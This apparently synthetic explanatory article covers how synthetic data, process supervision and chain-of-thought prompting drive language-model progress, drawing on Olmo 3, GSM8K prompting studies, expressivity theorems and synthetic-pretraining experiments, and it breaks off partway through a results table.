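# Synthetic data, process supervision and step-by-step reasoning as drivers of language model progress

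## How language models are trained and how their progress is measured

Developers use synthetic data, process supervision and step-by-step reasoning to improve large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Synthetic data is training text written by a model or another program, whereas the older practice was to collect text from people. Process supervision is feedback on the intermediate steps of a solution as well as on its result. Step-by-step reasoning means that a model writes out its intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Observers often credit these techniques with the fast recent gains in mathematics and programming. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about how developers build a model and what the published scores measure.

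A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and the stages of training differ in the data they use and the signal that determines how the weights change.

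### From web pages to a reasoning model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, is one of the few developers that publish what happens at every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the institute released in full. The larger model has 32 billion weights and falls well short of the strongest commercial systems, but outsiders can follow its development from start to finish.

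Pretraining came first. The developers assembled a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens and stopped the 32-billion model after 5.5 trillion. About three quarters of the corpus was web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% program code, with mathematical web pages making up most of the rest. The signal is the text itself. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that really follows, and training adjusts the weights to raise the sum

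log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

where P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two. If the corpus contains "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.3, the update pushes that number up. Nobody labels anything, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that follow it took over 90% of the project's computation.

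Mid-training raises the same sum on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and according to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual amount as 100 to 500 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used a mix of 100 billion tokens, about 58 billion of them synthetic by the developers' own labels: mathematical web pages rewritten by a model, tidied Python code, quiz questions made from Reddit and Wikipedia, and about 8 billion tokens of chains of thought.

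The model's average score in this stage rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on a set of mathematics benchmarks and from 29.8 to 39.7 on code. The new text may not account for all of the gain, because developers also shrink each weight update during mid-training, which affects scores by itself, and the final figures come from averaging the weights of two separate runs. To isolate the effect of a candidate dataset, Ettinger and colleagues usually compared it with a short control run on ordinary web pages. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, then extended the amount of text the model can take in at once from roughly 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

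Supervised fine-tuning turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. The data now consists of pairs, a prompt x and a response y, and only the response counts towards the sum:

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the two formulas and shows that the model still learns to predict the next token, but on different data. For Olmo 3, this data consisted of about 2.25 million examples, with chains of thought mainly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers then added a preference-tuning stage, which many recipes for reasoning models leave out. They paired a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model for each of up to 200,000 prompts, and trained Olmo 3 to favour the large model's response.

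In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text, whereas in the earlier stages all of the text came from elsewhere. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning, which shows a model examples of good answers, with reinforcement learning, which gives feedback on the answer the model itself produced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, and a verifier scores them. The verifier may be a program that compares the final number with a reference answer, a set of tests for a piece of code, or another model acting as judge. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward when it comes from one of the first two, which are automatic checks. Training then makes attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Olmo 3 had about 105,000 prompts for this stage. Its rollouts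 averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and writing them took about five times as much computation as updating the weights.

The name "base model" usually means the model before any fine-tuning, and Ettinger and colleagues use it in that sense. In some experiments they ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model, but their 32-billion reasoning model went through fine-tuning and preference tuning first. Their scores for the later stages look like this:

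| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps | Typical spread between repeat evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 0.54 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 0.56 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 0.25 |
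| GPQA (hard science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 1.48 |

The spread is the standard deviation across three evaluations of the same model, averaged over 14 models. Scores on competition mathematics and puzzles kept improving by much more than the spread. Changes in GPQA scores during reinforcement learning were no larger than the spread, and MATH scores were already near the maximum before that stage began.

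### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Take a small problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls; how many are left? The correct working is 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 30 = 18. Suppose a model makes two attempts:

- Attempt A: 4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 30 = 18.
- Attempt B: 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 28.

Outcome supervision grades only the final number. It passes A, whose two mistakes happen to cancel, and fails B. Process supervision marks both of A's steps wrong, but in B it marks the multiplication right and only the subtraction wrong. The two methods therefore rank the attempts in opposite order, and a model trained on the outcome alone becomes more likely to repeat A's bad arithmetic. However, judging every step is harder than comparing two numbers. Developers sometimes train a separate model, called a process reward model, to do it.

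Rewards also differ in how much credit they give an attempt. A sparse reward is 1 for complete success and 0 for everything else, so B gets 0. A dense reward gives partial credit, such as half a point for B's correct multiplication. Dense rewards often come from grading steps, but they don't have to. For programming problems, Ettinger and colleagues tried a dense reward equal to the share of tests a program passed and a sparse reward that was 1 only if it passed them all. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests gets 0.7 under the first and 0 under the second, and neither reward depends on how the model arrived at the program. For mathematics, they used a reward of 1 or 0.

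In reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, a model may fail every attempt in a group of attempts at a problem. Every score then equals the group average, so the group doesn't change the model's weights. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Because the model learns nothing from a problem until at least one attempt succeeds, it is useful to calculate the chance of at least one success.

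### One attempt or many

Researchers call that chance pass@k. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.02, the model succeeds on 2% of single attempts and looks as if it can't do the problem. With the same weights and 128 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^128, or about 0.075, so pass@128 is about 92.5%. In a group of 8 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 15%, so under a sparse reward about 85% of the groups for this problem would be useless for training.

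The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averages over a benchmark can be misleading. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and another always solves the same two problems and never any others. Both score 2% at k = 1, so pass@1 alone doesn't distinguish them. At k = 128, the first scores about 92.5% and the second still scores 2%.

Guessing can also produce a high pass@k, because each extra attempt is another chance to be right. On a question with four options, random choice has about a 90% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in eight tries. Pass@k records only whether any attempt was correct, so a user without a verifier still has to work out which one. The AIME scores in the table are instead averages over 32 attempts per problem, which estimate p with less noise than a single attempt would.

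### Expressing a gain as compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress, and benchmarks offer no common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as the unit. This is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

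1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and record its score.
2. Record the higher score of a model that has the same compute and also the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model without the technique would need five times the compute to reach the same capability, the gain is 5. On a graph of capability against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the technique shifts the curve to the left because each level of capability takes a fifth as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this shift in its newsletter using the term "effective compute", which means actual compute multiplied by the gain.

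A gain of 5 on one benchmark may disappear on another. In the 2023 estimates, fine-tuning a model on human instructions and preferences gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Training a verifier with process feedback instead of outcome feedback gave a gain of about 8 on one mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, often could give only a lower bound, and said they lacked high confidence in the individual figures. The ratio also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Having a verifier pick the best of 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

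The curve also doesn't have to move by the same factor at every level of compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. Switching to the Transformer gives a 6.3-fold efficiency gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain grows with compute, so the Transformer's curve is steeper as well as further to the left. A technique that looks minor in a small experiment may therefore matter a great deal in a large one, and a developer who only adds compute can appear to have found a better method. It is uncertain how far the pattern extends, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the study behind them extrapolated to 10^23. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are uncertain for the same reason.

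### What counts as a sudden jump

People use the word "jump" for three different comparisons, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A jump within a training run is a steep rise in a single model's scores during training. Olmo 3's 21-point rise in mathematics is an example, because each of the two mid-training runs added less than 2% to the tokens the model had already seen. The developers changed the data at that point, which explains the timing.

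When researchers compare finished models by training compute on the same benchmark, small models may score no better than chance while large ones do well, a pattern known as emergence. Ettinger and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP. For decisions about small models, they switched to a continuous measure called bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure improves when the correct answer becomes slightly more probable, even if the model still gets the question wrong.

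When a frontier developer's new flagship model outscores the previous one, it is hard to tell which changes caused the gain. Olmo is not a frontier system, but it shows the difficulty. Olmo 2's 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3.1, the version with 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, scored 78.1. The two models are the same size but differ in almost everything else, including whether they write a long chain of thought before answering. The stage-by-stage results show something the release scores alone do not, which is that the newer model had already scored 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning can't account for the full 77-point gain.

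A rise in any of these comparisons counts as a sudden jump if it is much faster than the preceding trend, visible on a continuous measure, and larger than the noise. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Olmo 3 rose from 47.6 to 68.1 between steps 750 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning. That gain is far larger than the spread Ettinger and colleagues measured on even their noisiest benchmarks. But the rise could have been steady or sudden, and telling which would require the scores in between.

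## Prompts that make a model reason in steps

The first large gains from chains of thought came from changing the prompt, the text that a user gives a model, without further training. In 2022, researchers found that a different prompt could triple a model's score on grade-school mathematics. Because the weights stay fixed, experiments with prompts show how much writing out steps can help by itself.

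### One problem under six methods

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples before the question. One question in the paper concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model replied that the cafeteria had 27 apples. After Wei and colleagues added the working to the example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They called this method chain-of-thought prompting and used the same eight hand-written examples for four of their five mathematics benchmarks.

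Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left examples out of the prompt, which makes it "zero-shot". They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its working. They then prompted the model again with the question and its working to get the final answer. The same sentence worked for arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about dates, so nobody had to write examples for each kind of task.

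Other researchers built more elaborate procedures on top of these prompts. Here is the apple problem under each:

| Method | What the user adds to the question | How the apple problem goes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Solved examples without working | 27 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Solved examples with working | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | The same working, without examples to copy |
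| Self-consistency | A vote over many separately sampled chains | Five chains end in 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3, so the answer is 9 |
| Least-to-most | A request to split the problem into easier questions and answer them in order | How many are left after lunch? 3. How many after buying 6? 9 |
| Tree search over thoughts | A program that asks for several possible next steps and a rating of each | The model proposes 23 − 20 = 3 and 20 + 6 = 26 and rates the second poorly, so the program continues from 3 |

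The first two rows give the outputs that Wei and colleagues printed, and the others are illustrations. Tree search can abandon a bad step, whereas a single chain usually carries an early mistake through to the end. But tree search needs many calls to the model for one answer. According to *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), such methods improve the quality of reasoning but typically require more computation.

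### The original gains

Most of the early results used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Kojima and colleagues put their own scores beside those from earlier papers, for a version of GPT-3 and for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights:

| Prompt | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 43.0 |
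| Eight examples, answers only | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Eight examples with working | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" and a vote | – | 70.1 |
| Eight examples with working and a vote | – | 74.4 |

Examples without worked steps added about five points, and including the steps added 33 to 39 more. With the steps, PaLM slightly outscored a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a trained verifier, which had scored 55. The steps helped more on harder problems. On problems that take a single operation, Wei and colleagues found very small gains or losses.

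The gains also depended on model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw them only in models of around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the necessary size keeps getting smaller, partly because developers now fine-tune models on chains of thought.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over chains of thought in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had the model write 40 chains for each question, picking tokens with some randomness so that the chains differed, and kept the most common final answer. They reasoned that there are often several routes to the correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. PaLM's GSM8K score rose from 56.5 with a single chain to 74.4 with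 voting, while the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose only from 4.1 to 7.3.

Voting succeeds only if the correct answer appears more often than every wrong one, whereas pass@k requires just one correct attempt. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of different numbers. Out of 40 chains, about 16 will reach the right answer, and it will almost certainly win. If the model is right 2% of the time and makes one particular mistake in half of its chains, a large sample will probably contain a correct chain, but the mistake will win the vote. Voting also works only where a program can match answers, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays that make the same point in different words would count as different answers.

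Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned a higher probability. Adjusted for length, these weights made almost no difference (74.1 with them, 74.4 without), because the model gave correct and incorrect chains similar probabilities. It could produce good solutions but couldn't pick them out, which is one reason researchers train separate verifiers.

### Extra computation for each written token

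A transformer computes each next token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can carry out in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question is. When the model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. A chain of 200 tokens therefore gives it 200 further passes, and later passes can use the results written down in earlier ones.

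A model might be asked for the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, each involving two cups. To answer in a single pass, it has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. If it writes the current order after every swap, each step is easy because it requires only the previous order and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this intuition into theorems. They asked which problems some transformer could solve, given the best possible weights, as the length n of the input grows:

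| Steps the transformer may write | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which very shallow circuits can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the cups, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

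The result for no steps comes from earlier work. To prove that steps add power, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, what the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. To determine what the tape holds at a given position, the transformer looks back for the most recent token that records a change there. Each written step thus simulates one step of the machine, so t written steps are enough for anything the machine can do in time t.

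Related papers reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks if they write out the derivation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) considers models that store each number with a constant number of bits. Such a model can't solve even everything in TC⁰ without steps, but with T steps it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the paper's experiments on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining permutations (the cup problem in mathematical form), writing steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all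 known results still place models that answer at once inside TC⁰.

These theorems have limits that matter in practice. The proof that models can solve more problems with steps than without depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also need a slightly modified transformer with idealised attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens. The results concern inputs of growing length, so they don't rule out a large model solving short cases in one pass.

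The biggest gap is that a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this about their own positive results. Their upper limits are safer to apply, because a model can't learn what no setting of its weights can do. Some theorists have since studied learning itself, for example in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), but a proof about a simplified training process doesn't establish what a commercial model has learned from web pages.

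Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes help on their own by prompting models to write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the models extra passes but recorded no intermediate results, and accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers. So the benefit seems to come from what the tokens record, as in the cup example, where each pass needs the order that the previous one wrote down.

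### Connecting facts that rarely occur together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, looked for an explanation in the training data. Documents usually deal with a few closely related topics. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France typically leaves out the climate of Paris. A model that has to state the climate of France's capital directly must rely on a connection it has seldom seen. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, both steps use connections that occur often. For three variables where A affects C only through B, the calculation is

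P(C | A) = Σ P(B | A) × P(C | B),

summed over the possible values of B.

The theorem covers a model trained only on neighbouring pairs of variables in a chain. It assumes a training objective that pulls all estimates part of the way towards equal probabilities. For two variables that never appeared together, nothing counteracts this pull, so the direct estimate is no better than a uniform guess. An estimate that goes through the variables in between keeps some of the true relationship. Suppose a variable has two possible values, the true probability of one is 0.9, and the estimate through the intermediate steps keeps 70% of the signal. That estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, whereas the direct estimate is 0.5.

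To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data. They generated networks of 100 variables with random links and held back 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked. Then they asked the models to predict one variable in each pair from the other. Intermediate steps improved the predictions only when each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of the network. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models given the ideal ones. Training on neighbourhoods and then reasoning in steps also took much less data than training on samples containing every variable.

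These experiments show that the effect can occur in networks selected for strong relationships between distant variables, but not how much of the gain in large models it explains. The effect is also separate from the limit on serial computation. Looking up a capital and then its climate takes only two steps, and a model with dozens of layers has enough depth for both in a single pass.

### Mostly mathematics and symbols

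If steps help mainly by carrying intermediate results forward, the gains should be largest on tasks with many such results. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, chains of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding a shortest path, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, they raised the average from 56.1 to 56.8.

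The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

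Sprague and colleagues then tested planning and execution separately. They had each model translate a word problem into a short Python program. The model then either gave the answer straight from the program or worked through the program in writing, or a Python interpreter ran it. On many of the datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain, and models needed to work through the steps in writing to score well. The interpreter beat the model's written steps in most settings. This supports the serial-computation account, since an interpreter does the same bookkeeping without mistakes. It also means that a conventional program helps more than a chain of thought on many of the problems where chains of thought are most useful.

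The evidence for Prystawski and colleagues' account is weaker on questions that require a model to combine several facts. On StrategyQA, 10 of the 14 models improved significantly, but Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement on MuSiQue.

Even the gains in mathematics need qualifying, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers from several prompts.

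### Models that already reason

All of this applies to models that would otherwise have answered almost immediately. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought by default, so prompting them to reason in steps adds less.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They asked every question 25 times per prompt and compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. For models trained to reason, average scores changed as follows:

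| Reasoning model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9% |
| o4-mini | +3.1% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | −3.3% |

The step-by-step prompt made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds per question. For the five non-reasoning models, the average gain ranged from 4.4%, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5%. Their responses took 35% to 600% longer and used significantly more tokens. Some also became less consistent. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, answered all 25 repetitions correctly on 17.2% fewer questions. Comparing the step-by-step prompt with an instruction to answer directly probably overstates its benefit for these older models, because many of them write some working when given no instruction. The reasoning models came out in the first half of 2025, and the exact figures may not apply to their successors.

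*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revisits GSM8K with three small models from 2024. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. None of them is a reasoning model like o3-mini.

| Model | Best score with human-written examples | Question only | Question and "Let's think step by step" |
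|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 74.2 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

The famous sentence still adds 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for Mathstral and Qwen. Worked examples, which tripled PaLM's score in 2022, lowered Mathstral's by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples interfere when a model already has its own way of laying out a solution. When they used examples that Mathstral had generated itself, most of the loss disappeared. For Qwen, the paper's text gives 83.4 as the best score with human-written examples, but its full results include a score of 87.6, so the loss is about one point, not five.

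Such comparisons partly measure formatting. With the same reasoning prompt and one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0 when a simple rule looked for the answer in the dataset's own format and 86.9 when a further prompt asked the model to state its answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of spatial reasoning that required answers in JSON, a strict data format. At one level of the test, a prompt to reason raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 15.6 points. At another level, most of the open models lost 14 to 27 points, largely because they stopped producing valid JSON. Mistral 7B's share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A low score after a reasoning prompt may therefore mean only that writing out the reasoning kept the model from following the required format.

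### Steps as imitation

Some researchers doubt that the written steps reflect how a model reaches its answer. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the prompt merely constrains a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its pretraining text. This makes little difference to scores on familiar kinds of problems, because a faithful imitation of correct arithmetic still produces the right number. It would matter on unfamiliar problems, where a model might copy the form of an argument but get the substance wrong.

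Wei and colleagues tested whether the steps affect the answer by having models give the answer first and the working afterwards. Accuracy was about the same as with no working, so the gain depended on the steps coming first. They also read 50 chains of reasoning that had led LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, to correct answers, and found that only two had done so by coincidence. Among 50 that had led to wrong answers, 46% were correct apart from a minor slip, such as a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings.

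A vote over several chains can often correct a slip of that kind, but not a misunderstanding that recurs in most of the chains. Rewording the prompt may not remove the misunderstanding either, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It can only make some of the text that the model is already able to write more likely. The benefit also doesn't carry over to the next question, and a user who wants 40 chains has to pay for 40 chains again. To make the gain last, developers have to change the model itself, by fine-tuning it on written solutions or by rewarding its successful attempts in reinforcement learning.

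## Machine-written text in pretraining

Developers can change the text a model is pretrained on, as well as adjust the model afterwards with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their main problem with pretraining text is a shortage of good pages. Filters throw out most of what a web crawler collects. In *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), for example, a standard quality filter kept only 7.2 billion of 72 billion tokens. Developers can show a model the good pages several times, but it learns less from each repetition. They can also have an existing model write more text. *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study by Datology AI, which sells data curation, lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers have reported heavy use of rewritten web text or clear gains from it.

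### Rewritten pages and invented textbooks

Most synthetic pretraining text comes from one of two methods. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page. In the textbook method, the model takes only a topic from a page and writes new teaching material about it.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for both, with samples of the output. One source page is an advertisement for a Porsche 911 intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a turbocharged engine. The page repeats the product name three times in a row, then gives cramped sales copy and a list of model years. The researchers, most of them at Meta, asked a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to turn the page into a full article in the style of Wikipedia. It produced three tidy paragraphs with the same facts. A second prompt asked for questions and answers that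 covered the whole page. One question was about the cooling area of the standard part, and the model answered that it had 100% more cooling area than the standard part. Kang and colleagues removed only outputs that were far too short or too long, so such mistakes could stay in the training text.

For textbooks, they first had the model read a page and write a ten-chapter outline for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. In a second prompt, they requested each chapter, about 450 tokens long, often with exercises and answers. Their sample outline, for a textbook on the spring training of the Baltimore Orioles, a baseball team, wrongly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's fields. The chapter prompt contained the outline but not the original page, so any further facts had to come from the generator's weights. A rephrasing model can also make mistakes, but it has the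 source in its input.

Training on synthetic textbooks was the first approach to become prominent. In 2023, Microsoft's phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models. Hugging Face then reproduced the approach openly with Cosmopedia, a collection of more than 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. However, later phi models again included selected web pages. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft, in its report on Phi-4, credits synthetic text with better reasoning but acknowledges weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

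Maini and colleagues introduced a rephrasing method called WRAP in early 2024. It needs only a small model to generate the text, because the knowledge comes from the original web page. According to Datology AI, WRAP made pretraining more than three times faster. Early synthetic data projects used different models, web data and tests, which made it hard to tell how much the synthetic text itself contributed.

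### A thousand models trained from scratch

Kang and colleagues tried to settle this by training more than 1,000 models under the same conditions. The models had between 100 million and 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. The three kinds of synthetic text were Wikipedia-style articles, questions and answers, and textbooks. The main experiments used one kind at a time, which made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training text.

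They measured validation loss, the average negative log probability that a model gives to each token of text held back from training. A lower loss means better prediction. The held-back text included patents, court opinions, medical papers, film subtitles and books, but no sets of code or mathematics. For models with 1 billion weights, they fitted the loss L to the number of training tokens D with the formula

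L(D) = B / D^b + E.

B and b describe how quickly the loss falls as the amount of text grows, and E is the floor that it approaches but never reaches. A fit to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. The researchers then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens. The 1-billion-weight models compared with web text alone as follows:

| Training text | Result |
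|---|---|
| Rephrased text only, in either style | No significant improvement |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training text at larger budgets |
| Two thirds rephrased, one third web | Similar to one third rephrased |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |

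A speed-up of 5 to 10 times can correspond to a small difference in loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is 0.3 and web text alone brings the loss to 0.10 above its floor after 200 billion tokens. A mixture with the same B and b but a floor 0.08 lower reaches the same loss when it is still 0.18 above its own floor. That requires (0.10/0.18)^(1/0.3), or about 0.14, times as much text, which is 28 billion tokens, a sevenfold speed-up. Earlier in training, when web text is still 0.40 above its floor, the same mixture is less than twice as fast, so the speed-up can grow with the token budget.

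The speed-up also doesn't count the computation needed to generate the text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and generation takes about two. A 7-billion-weight generator therefore uses about 14 billion operations to write a token, and a 1-billion-weight model uses about 6 billion to train on it. If a third of the text is synthetic, a sevenfold reduction in tokens becomes roughly a fourfold reduction in computation, not counting the operations needed to read the source pages. The added computation matters less when the new model is much larger than the generator, or when developers reuse the text for several models.

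In a finer search over the proportions, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small experiments towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. Kang and colleagues list no shares between 20% and 50% for this search, so the 30% figures are approximate.

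Kang and colleagues also investigated why mixtures of synthetic and web text do well. Synthetic text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, and Common Crawl's word frequencies were closest to those of the test documents. If only similarity to the test documents mattered, web text alone should have performed best, but it did not. They concluded that mixtures balance quality against variety in some more complicated way, which they did not identify.

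A larger generator didn't reliably produce better training text. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrase the same pages and trained 1-billion-weight models on the results. Text from the 8-billion-weight generator was consistently better than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator's text was no better than the 8-billion one's when the pages were rephrased as questions and answers, and consistently worse when they were rephrased as Wikipedia-style articles. The test used only 5 billion training tokens, at most a fifth of them synthetic.

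The main result may not apply to frontier models. Synthetic text looked less favourable when Kang and colleagues held the text at 50 billion tokens and increased the size of the model than when they increased the amount of text. They tested no model with more than 3 billion weights. One Mistral model generated all the synthetic text for the main experiments. A lower loss on patents and subtitles also doesn't necessarily mean better answers to questions. Most importantly, the web text was unfiltered, so the synthetic text may have looked good partly because the web text was poor.

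### Comparisons with better web text

Yu and Xiong compared rephrased text with web pages that had passed a quality filter. They also filtered the rephrased text and combined equal amounts of the two. Their scores average 22 benchmarks on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

| Weights in the trained model | Filtered web only | With WRAP-style rewriting | With rewriting by a 70-billion model | With a 1-billion rephraser trained for the job |
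|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.217 |
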